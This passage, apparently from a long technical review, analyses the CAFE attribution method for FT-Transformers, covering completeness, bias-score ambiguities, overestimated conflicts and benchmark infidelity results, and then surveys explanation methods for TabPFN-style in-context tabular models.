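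The two methods differ if a sigmoid follows instead. The proportional rule gives the two branches scores of 26.2 and −25.7, while removing each branch separately changes the output by only 0.52 and −0.47. CAFE subtracts the sigmoid's reference output of 0.5 and caps the linear flows, which gives 0.518 and −0.493 for any value of $c$. These scores sum to the observed change of 0.025 and are close to the leave-one-out effects.

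The two-column table from the previous section shows the whole forward pass. The column values of 2 and −1 become tokens of 2.2 and −0.4, and [CLS] starts at 0.5. If the tokeniser counts as a linear layer with biases, the totals for the new [CLS] vector are

$$s^+=0.5+0.2\cdot0.5+0.5\cdot2.2+0.3\cdot0.1=1.73,\qquad s^-=0.3\cdot0.5=0.15.$$

Their difference is the output, 1.58. The backward pass gives the first column 1.00, the second −0.15 and the biases 0.73. These are the same scores we got by freezing the attention weights, because CAFE adds nothing where the network is linear.

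Suppose a later neuron adds a bias of −2 and applies a ReLU. The ReLU's input is −0.42, so it outputs zero and gradient × input gives every source zero. CAFE with $c=1$ starts with a positive total of 1.73 and a negative total of 2.15. It keeps the positive total and scales the negative one down to 1.73. The columns then get 1.00 and −0.12, and the biases get −0.88. These scores indicate that the first column pushed the neuron towards switching on and the biases prevented it.

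The FT-Transformers that Dejl and colleagues trained use GELU in their feed-forward layers. Some other versions have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two factors together. The adaptation has no rule for this product, so a user would have to freeze one factor or add a rule.

### What the scores sum to

Dejl and colleagues prove completeness for any value of $c$, but the proof covers only input, linear and activation layers. Each step shows that if $s^+-s^-$ equals the value minus the reference value before a layer, the same is true after it. The argument extends to the FT-Transformer if the reference pass uses the same frozen quantities as the actual pass. Attention is then multiplication by a fixed matrix. Layer normalisation is multiplication by a fixed number plus a constant. A residual connection adds two pairs of totals that each satisfy the equation, so their sum satisfies it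 too. The final scores therefore obey

$$\sum_i(s_i^+-s_i^-)+s_{\text{bias}}^+-s_{\text{bias}}^-=f(x)-\tilde f_0(x').$$

Here $\tilde f_0$ is the model with all bias-like terms removed and its attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed at their values for the actual row $x$. If the reference is zero and the activation functions map zero to zero, as ReLU and GELU do, then $\tilde f_0(x')$ is zero. The scores then account for the entire logit even though the model is frozen, because the frozen model and the real one give the same output at $x$.

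A nonzero reference makes the total harder to interpret. In the two-column example, suppose the reference row is (1, 0). The columns then score 0.50 and −0.15, the biases still score 0.73, and the total is 1.08. This total is the original row's prediction, 1.58, minus the 0.50 that the frozen model outputs for the reference row without biases. The real model keeps its biases and recalculates the attention weights for the reference row. If those weights are 0.6 for [CLS] and 0.3 and 0.1 for the columns, it predicts 1.17. The two predictions therefore differ by 0.41, which matches neither the total of 1.08 nor the columns' sum of 0.35. As a result, these scores don't directly show how a customer's prediction differs from an average customer's.

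### Where the constants go

The paper doesn't specify how CAFE should count the tokeniser's biases, and the README of the accompanying code, *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks*, doesn't mention them either. The phrase "like an input layer" allows at least three readings, all of which are complete.

| Reading | First column | Second column | Bias score | Reference output | Total of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
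| Tokeniser is a linear layer with biases | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Tokens are the inputs, with a zero vector as reference | 1.10 | −0.12 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Tokens are the inputs, with the tokens of a zero row as reference | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.45 |

The first reading is the most useful because it separates the effect of a column's value from that of its learned bias. The second has the problem described earlier for software that stops at the tokens. In the third, the tokeniser's biases count towards the reference output instead of the scores.

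The same question applies to the frozen mean. In the earlier example of the vector (3, 2, 1), freezing the mean left a constant of −2.449. CAFE could add this constant to the bias score or subtract the same mean in the reference pass, which would make −2.449 the reference value. The equation holds either way, but the choice changes the reference point for the next activation function, so it can also change the columns' scores.

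Counting the constant as a bias would also mix the columns' effects into the bias score. Computing the mean from the inputs while propagating scores backward, as Ali and colleagues do, would avoid both problems. This would be easy because CAFE's rules already cover linear operations such as subtracting a mean. Until the method specifies these choices, anyone who reports a CAFE bias score should check the code and say which terms the score contains.

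### Effects that never occur

CAFE's separate positive and negative totals can grow even when the signals always cancel. Suppose one route adds $10x$ to the residual stream, where $x$ is the column's value, and a later route subtracts $10x$. The column then has no effect on the result, but at $x=1$ it gets a positive score of 10 and a negative score of 10, and the conflict score can be just as large. This is a realistic concern for transformers, because Janiak and colleagues found that trained language models contain heads that remove what earlier heads added.

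The combined score is zero in that example, but an activation function can make it nonzero. Suppose column A reaches a ReLU through two routes that contribute 5 and −5, and column B contributes −1. The ReLU's input is −1 and its output is zero. Column A never affects the output, and B can't lower it below zero. The positive contributions total 5 and the negative ones total 6 in magnitude, and CAFE with $c=1$ keeps 5 of each. Column A gets $5-\tfrac56\cdot5=0.83$ and column B gets −0.83. If we merge A's two routes into one weight of zero, both scores become zero.

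The scores thus depend on how a program divides the linear steps. In an attention head, only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result, but CAFE gives different totals for the product and for the two separate matrices. If the value matrix copies a number into two components and the output matrix subtracts one from the other, the product is zero, but CAFE applied to the separate matrices still counts the number once as positive and once as negative.

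This effect could be large in wide models. A linear layer transforms the sum $s^++s^-$ as if each weight were replaced by its absolute value. Dejl and colleagues' FT-Transformers are 128 dimensions wide, and in a random rotation of that size, the absolute weights in each row sum to about 9. At each such matrix, $s^++s^-$ would grow about ninefold, while the vector's length would stay the same. Trained matrices aren't random rotations, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a large conflict score in a transformer may partly reflect how the matrices mix components rather than disagreement between columns.

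Dejl and colleagues accept that CAFE violates implementation invariance, since it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. They argue that this invariance conflicts with the aim of finding features that cancel without changing the output. This defence is reasonable for the heart-attack neuron, where removing one symptom changes the result, but weaker for routes that cancel for every input, because there is then no effect to reveal.

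They also give their own example of overestimation:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\big).$$

The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU always outputs zero. At $x=1$ with a zero reference, the bias contributes 1 to the inner sum and $x$ contributes −1. CAFE with $c=1$ preserves both as a cancelled effect, the minus sign between the ReLUs reverses their signs, and the outer ReLU preserves them again. The final scores are +1 for $x$ and −1 for the bias. This happens because CAFE applies the activation rule to each neuron separately, without checking whether any input could produce the effect it preserves.

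A smaller $c$ reduces this error quickly with depth. Each of the two ReLUs multiplies the cancelled effect by $c$, so $c=0.5$ gives 0.25 and −0.25. For the same reason, a smaller $c$ weakens genuine conflicts that pass through several inactive neurons.

### Conflicts that CAFE misses

The activation rule evaluates GELU at only a few points and can miss a dip between them. If a GELU receives −2 and −5, its combined input is −7 and its output is almost zero, close to its output at the reference input of zero. CAFE therefore gives both inputs a score of about zero, even though the −2 alone would produce an output of −0.05. Dejl and colleagues considered searching for every peak and trough of the function, but judged that this would add complexity and improve the scores little.

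CAFE also misses competition for attention, which is a more important gap for transformers. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, removing B would raise the output from 0.119 to 1. B therefore counteracts A, which is a conflict under Dejl and colleagues' definition. CAFE gives A a score of 0.119 and B a score of zero because it holds the attention weights constant. Raising $c$ doesn't help, since $c$ applies only at activation functions. The columns of an FT-Transformer compete for attention in every layer, so CAFE can detect conflicts in the feed-forward layers but misses those in the softmax.

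## How well do propagated scores explain tabular transformers?

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on FT-Transformers trained on seven datasets. Four come from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods: COMPAS (reoffending), HELOC (home equity loans), Adult (income) and German Credit. The others are Titanic (passenger survival), Covertype (forest type) and part of MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, used to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die within 30 days from nine facts about them. For each dataset, they trained five small models with two transformer blocks each and averaged the results.

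Their main measure was infidelity, the squared error between the output changes that the scores predict and the actual changes. To perturb the inputs, they added random noise to the numeric columns and redrew some categories at random. The smaller perturbations used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 10% chance of redrawing each category. The larger ones used 0.75 and 20%. Their version of infidelity ignores the overall scale of the scores, so a method isn't penalised if all its scores are half the right size.

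Even the smaller perturbations are substantial. In the three datasets from outside OpenXAI, numeric columns are scaled so that one unit is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the noise typically moves a value by a large part of its normal range.

The table gives infidelity for the smaller perturbations (lower is better). DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of column orders.

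| Method | COMPAS | HELOC | Adult | German Credit | Titanic | MIMIC-IV | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.085 | 0.783 | 5.72 | 0.98 | 4.21 | 6.35 | 44.47 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.080 | 0.783 | 5.68 | 0.97 | 4.20 | 5.90 | 44.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.996 | 0.765 | 5.61 | 0.96 | 4.17 | 6.40 | 44.17 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.995 | 0.765 | 5.60 | 0.98 | 4.32 | 6.16 | 43.46 |
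| CAFE, $c=0$ | 1.005 | 0.760 | 5.66 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 5.78 | 43.87 |
| CAFE, $c=0.5$ | 0.982 | 0.760 | 5.68 | 0.89 | 3.89 | 6.06 | 43.90 |
| CAFE, $c=1$ | 0.983 | 0.761 | 5.70 | 0.91 | 3.93 | 6.25 | 44.00 |

With the recommended $c=0.5$, CAFE beat every comparably fast method on five of the seven datasets. Its lead was about 7% on German Credit and Titanic, but below 1.5% on COMPAS, HELOC and Covertype. It lost to integrated gradients on Adult (5.68 against 5.61) and to DeepLIFT on MIMIC-IV (6.06 against 5.90). The five wins and two losses were the same with the larger perturbations.

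CAFE also beat Shapley sampling on five datasets, losing on Adult and Covertype. Shapley sampling took between 11 and 78 times as long.

These results are hard to interpret. The published tables give averages over five models without the spread between them, so the difference between 0.760 and 0.765 on HELOC could be due to chance. The tables also don't include a baseline with all scores set to zero, whose infidelity would be the average squared change in the output. Every method had an infidelity between 43 and 45 on Covertype, and without that baseline for comparison, all of them may be predicting only a small part of the change.

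CAFE's largest advantage is also on the weakest models, those trained on German Credit. Their accuracy was 0.64, and always predicting "good" would probably do better, since about 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good credit risks. Dejl and colleagues argue that attribution methods should work equally well on less accurate models. That is fair, but I would give more weight to an advantage on a model accurate enough that someone might use it.

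### Freezing or conflict detection?

Dejl and colleagues left out LRP because the software they used did not support it for FT-Transformers. As a result, none of the baselines froze the attention weights or the normalisation statistics, while CAFE froze both. In the text experiments by Ali and colleagues, freezing the normalisation divisor alone accounted for most of the improvement over gradient × input, so the same could be true here.

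Dejl and colleagues tested plain feed-forward networks on the same datasets, and these networks have no attention or layer normalisation to freeze. On six of the seven datasets, CAFE with $c=0$ had exactly the same infidelity as gradient × input and LRP. Raising $c$ to 0.5 reduced infidelity from 14.52 to 11.89 on HELOC and from 12.85 to 11.94 on COMPAS, but made no difference on German Credit. CAFE's gain in plain networks therefore comes from handling conflicts.

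In the FT-Transformers, it mostly comes from elsewhere. The next table splits the change in infidelity into two steps, using the figures above.

| Step | COMPAS | HELOC | Adult | German Credit | Titanic | MIMIC-IV | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input to CAFE with $c=0$ | −7.4% | −2.9% | −1.0% | −10.2% | −6.7% | −9.0% | −1.3% |
| CAFE with $c=0$ to $c=0.5$ | −2.3% | 0.0% | +0.4% | +1.1% | −1.0% | +4.8% | +0.1% |

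The first step, which includes freezing, CAFE's slopes for the GELU activation and its different treatment of biases, helps on every dataset. The second step, conflict handling alone, helps on two datasets and hurts on four, most of all on MIMIC-IV. With the larger perturbations, conflict handling helps on five datasets, but never by more than 2%. CAFE with $c=0$, which doesn't count any cancelled effects, also beats the fast baselines on five of the seven datasets.

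CAFE with $c=0$ is close to CP-LRP with a fixed slope for each activation function, differing mainly in its frozen mean and its cap on scores. Its row in the first table is therefore the best available guess at how LRP would have done, and it suggests that LRP would have been a much stronger baseline than those in the paper.

A small experiment could settle the question. It would start from gradient × input on the same models, freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, first separately and then together, and then add fixed activation slopes. If infidelity falls to the level of CAFE with $c=0$, freezing and fixed slopes explain the gain. If a gap remains, the cap or the treatment of biases must matter. Adding AttnLRP would show whether scores for queries and keys help in a model where every column must pass through attention. The experiment should report the spread between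 models and include a row for zero scores.

### Why the middle setting does well

Dejl and colleagues expected $c=0.5$ to beat $c=1$ on real data, because conflicts there are more complex and the scores that capture them are noisier. A simpler reason is visible in the heart-attack neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, where CAFE gives the two symptoms scores of $0.9c$ and $-0.9c$. Removing the first symptom leaves the output at zero, but the scores predict a drop of $0.9c$. Removing the second raises the output by 0.9, but the scores predict a rise of $0.9c$. The squared errors sum to

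$$(0.9c)^2+(0.9-0.9c)^2,$$

which is 0.81 at $c=0$ and $c=1$, but only 0.405 at $c=0.5$. The middle setting predicts neither removal correctly, but squared error rewards the compromise. (A version of the metric that ignores scale would treat $c=0.5$ and $c=1$ alike for this single neuron. In a network that also contains active neurons, one common factor can't correct both kinds of score.)

Dejl and colleagues count a neuron as in conflict when it is inactive despite having nonzero inputs. By this measure, conflicts are common in both types of network, affecting on average 49% of neurons in the plain networks and 30% in the FT-Transformers. The HELOC results fit the idea that conflict handling helps most where conflicts are frequent. HELOC's plain network had the highest share of neurons in conflict, 80%, and gained the most from $c=0.5$, while its FT-Transformers had the lowest share, 24%,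 and gained nothing. However, Covertype's FT-Transformers also gained nothing, even though they had the highest share of any FT-Transformers, 37%.

The share counts neurons without weighting them by how much each one affects the output. It also leaves out competition for attention, so 30% doesn't mean that columns conflict less in a transformer.

### What the other tests add

CAFE did better when Dejl and colleagues used it to explain a random sample of internal neurons instead of the final output. It had lower infidelity than every fast baseline on all seven datasets with $c=0.5$ and on six with $c=0$, so most of this advantage does not depend on conflict handling either.

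When the input changed very slightly, CAFE's scores with $c=0.5$ changed least among the fast methods on four datasets, and integrated gradients' scores changed least on the other three. CAFE's explanations of FT-Transformers tend to involve more columns. On German Credit, its scores had the same entropy as an even spread over about 11 inputs, compared with 3 for gradient × input.

Tests with known answers exist only for plain networks. Dejl and colleagues generated data in which a binary feature can cancel the effect of a numeric one. They defined the correct scores as the full cancelled effect, counted once as positive and once as negative. In one setting, CAFE with $c=1$ had an error of 0.35, compared with 1.59 for Shapley sampling and 3.18 for integrated gradients. But Shapley values assign half of a cancelled effect by definition, so even exact Shapley values can't match these scores.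 The test shows that CAFE computes what it is meant to, but not that the full cancelled effect is the right answer.

The conflict score for a whole prediction has more independent support. Dejl and colleagues trained models, including one-layer FT-Transformers, on data with two identical category columns, either of which determined the label. The conflict scores rose when they changed the second column to disagree with the first, and fell when they blanked it out. A useful warning signal should behave this way, although the data were very simple.

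The evidence for the bias score consists of examples. No metric in the paper tests it, because infidelity is measured by changing only the columns. In one example, the model gave a 77-year-old MIMIC-IV patient a probability of only 0.35 of dying within 30 days, but the patient died in that period. CAFE attributes the error mainly to a negative bias that outweighed the patient's age. DeepLIFT can't show this because it has no bias score.

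In the same examples, gender had a fairly strong negative score for all four patients, male or female. Dejl and colleagues suspect that the model uses gender to store part of its default prediction. The zero reference would produce the same pattern, because each patient has a 1 in exactly one of the two gender columns, so any effect the columns share is constant across patients. Choosing one gender as the base category would move this shared effect into the bias score.

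### Attention weights as column importance

The original FT-Transformer paper, by Gorishniy and colleagues, uses a much quicker method. It averages the attention weights from [CLS] to each column over all heads, layers and rows, which requires one forward pass per row. The paper compares the resulting ranking with permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, the rank correlation with permutation importance was 0.81 for the attention weights and 0.84 for integrated gradients, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08 over five runs.

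They conclude that averaged attention works well for the amount of computation it needs, which seems right for roughly ranking columns across a dataset. But California Housing has only eight columns. On data with 72 clinical variables, Biccari and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention rollout and approximate Shapley values, although rollout combines attention weights differently from averaging.

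Averaged attention can't explain an individual prediction. The weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a column raised or lowered the prediction, and a column can receive attention even when its token contains only a bias. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same averaging to every pair of columns and treats the result as a graph of interactions. A weight in that graph still measures how much one column's token attends to another's, which may have little to do with how the two columns combine to change the prediction.

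### Shapley values and built-in effects

Shapley methods treat the model as a black box. They change columns and rerun the whole model, recomputing the attention weights, so a column's score includes its effect on attention. This makes them a useful check on methods that freeze attention, if there is enough compute for the extra runs. They had no consistent advantage in the CAFE experiments, but those experiments added noise to all columns, which is not the kind of change that Shapley values describe.

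Another option is to design the model so that its effects are readable from the start. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) adapt a tabular transformer to identify marginal feature effects, meaning the effect of each column alone as its value changes. Classical additive models have this property because they sum one curve per column, but they often predict less accurately. Thielmann and colleagues report that their model can predict as well as black-box models and recover the marginal effects even when columns interact.

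If an insurer wants to know how risk changes with driver age in general, a marginal effect curve is better than thousands of separate attribution scores. For one customer, the curve is incomplete whenever age interacts with another column, and the interaction's effect still has to be assigned to one column or split between them. The constant is also still ambiguous, since adding 1 to a curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves the predictions unchanged. Statisticians usually fix this by giving each curve an average of zero, a convention that propagation methods could copy.

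### Models that read the training data

An FT-Transformer learns from a single table. TabPFN and similar models learn from many tables in advance, in TabPFN's case millions of synthetic ones. The user then supplies labelled rows and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label in one forward pass without changing its weights. The prediction depends on every labelled row and on the new row's columns, so both might need scores.

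Most existing explanations score only the columns. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) observes that work on explaining tabular models has mostly computed feature importance after the fact, and studies the model's internal representations instead. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds an estimate of Shapley values into the model, which avoids the computation that sampling requires. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance without access to the model it explains, which is convenient but can't show how that model works.

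*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) compared TabPFN's attention with its Shapley values on synthetic data with 1,500 labelled rows, two informative columns and six random ones. By the last layer, attention concentrated on the two informative columns, which also had by far the largest Shapley values. The informative columns still ranked first when more random columns brought the total number of columns to 512. This is an easy test, because separating informative columns from pure noise doesn't require dividing credit correctly between two columns that both matter.

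Research on how these models use labelled rows suggests that freezing attention would be a poor choice for them. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that attention between rows in TabPFNv2 suddenly concentrates at layer 9, where the largest weight averages 0.925. A vote over the training labels with these weights had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Making the weights equal cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class.

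Suppose three labelled rows have labels 1, 0 and 1 and weights 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, giving a vote of 0.93. With frozen weights, the labels get scores of 0.90, 0 and 0.03. The new row gets no score from this step, although its columns determined which labelled rows it matched. With equal weights, the vote would have been 0.67 for any new row. The second label also gets zero, despite pulling the vote down. If we coded the labels as 1 and −1, it would get −0.07. A method for TabPFN therefore needs scores for queries and keys, and a sensible reference value for the labels.

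Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, score the labelled rows without propagating anything through the attention layers. They take the vector that the model computes for each row and fit a linear model that predicts the labels from these vectors. The influence of labelled row $i$ on a query row $q$ is then

$$s_{iq}=(m_q^{\top}H^{-1}m_i)\,(r_q^{\top}r_i),$$

where $m$ is a row's vector, $r$ is the linear model's error on that row, and $H$ adjusts for how the vectors are distributed. The influence is positive if the two rows have similar vectors and the linear model errs in the same direction on both, because giving row $i$ more weight would then reduce both errors.

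The formula assumes that removing one labelled row leaves the other vectors unchanged. With 4,096 labelled rows, those vectors changed by about 0.5% of their length. The method takes two to three seconds, while exact leave-one-out needs a forward pass for each labelled row.

Benihaddadene and colleagues tested the method on 38 datasets with two models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT. Its rank correlation with leave-one-out was 0.67 on TabICLv2 and 0.79 on TabDPT. Integrated gradients, with padding as the baseline for each row, reached only 0.20 on TabDPT. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, their method ranked the corrupted rows well above the rest.

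Those correlations are for self-influence, a row's effect on the error for its own label. The version that averages a row's influence on other predictions is closer to explaining a new prediction, but it reached only 0.33 on TabICLv2. Both versions measure the effect on the loss, so they need the true label of the row being predicted. They are better suited to cleaning data than to telling a customer why the model made its prediction.

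A preprint search in December 2026 found no propagation rules for tabular transformers. However, studies such as *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) use causal interventions to locate the functions of TabPFN's attention heads. The rules for residual connections and normalisation should carry over directly. TabPFN attends across both rows and columns, so one backward pass could score every cell of the table. A table of 1,500 labelled rows, with eight columns and a label, has about 13,500 cells. Summing the cell scores by row would give scores for the labelled examples, and summing them by column would give feature scores with the same total.

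The bias score would need a new definition. According to Hu and Ghelichi, TabPFN v2 can identify columns by random vectors that it draws afresh for each prediction. These vectors contain no data, so they belong with the bias-like terms, but they are not constant, and a column's score could change between runs. Whether the labelled rows count as bias or as inputs depends on the purpose of the explanation. A bank explaining one decision could count them as bias because they are the same for every new customer, while a data scientist looking for bad labels would have to treat them as inputs.
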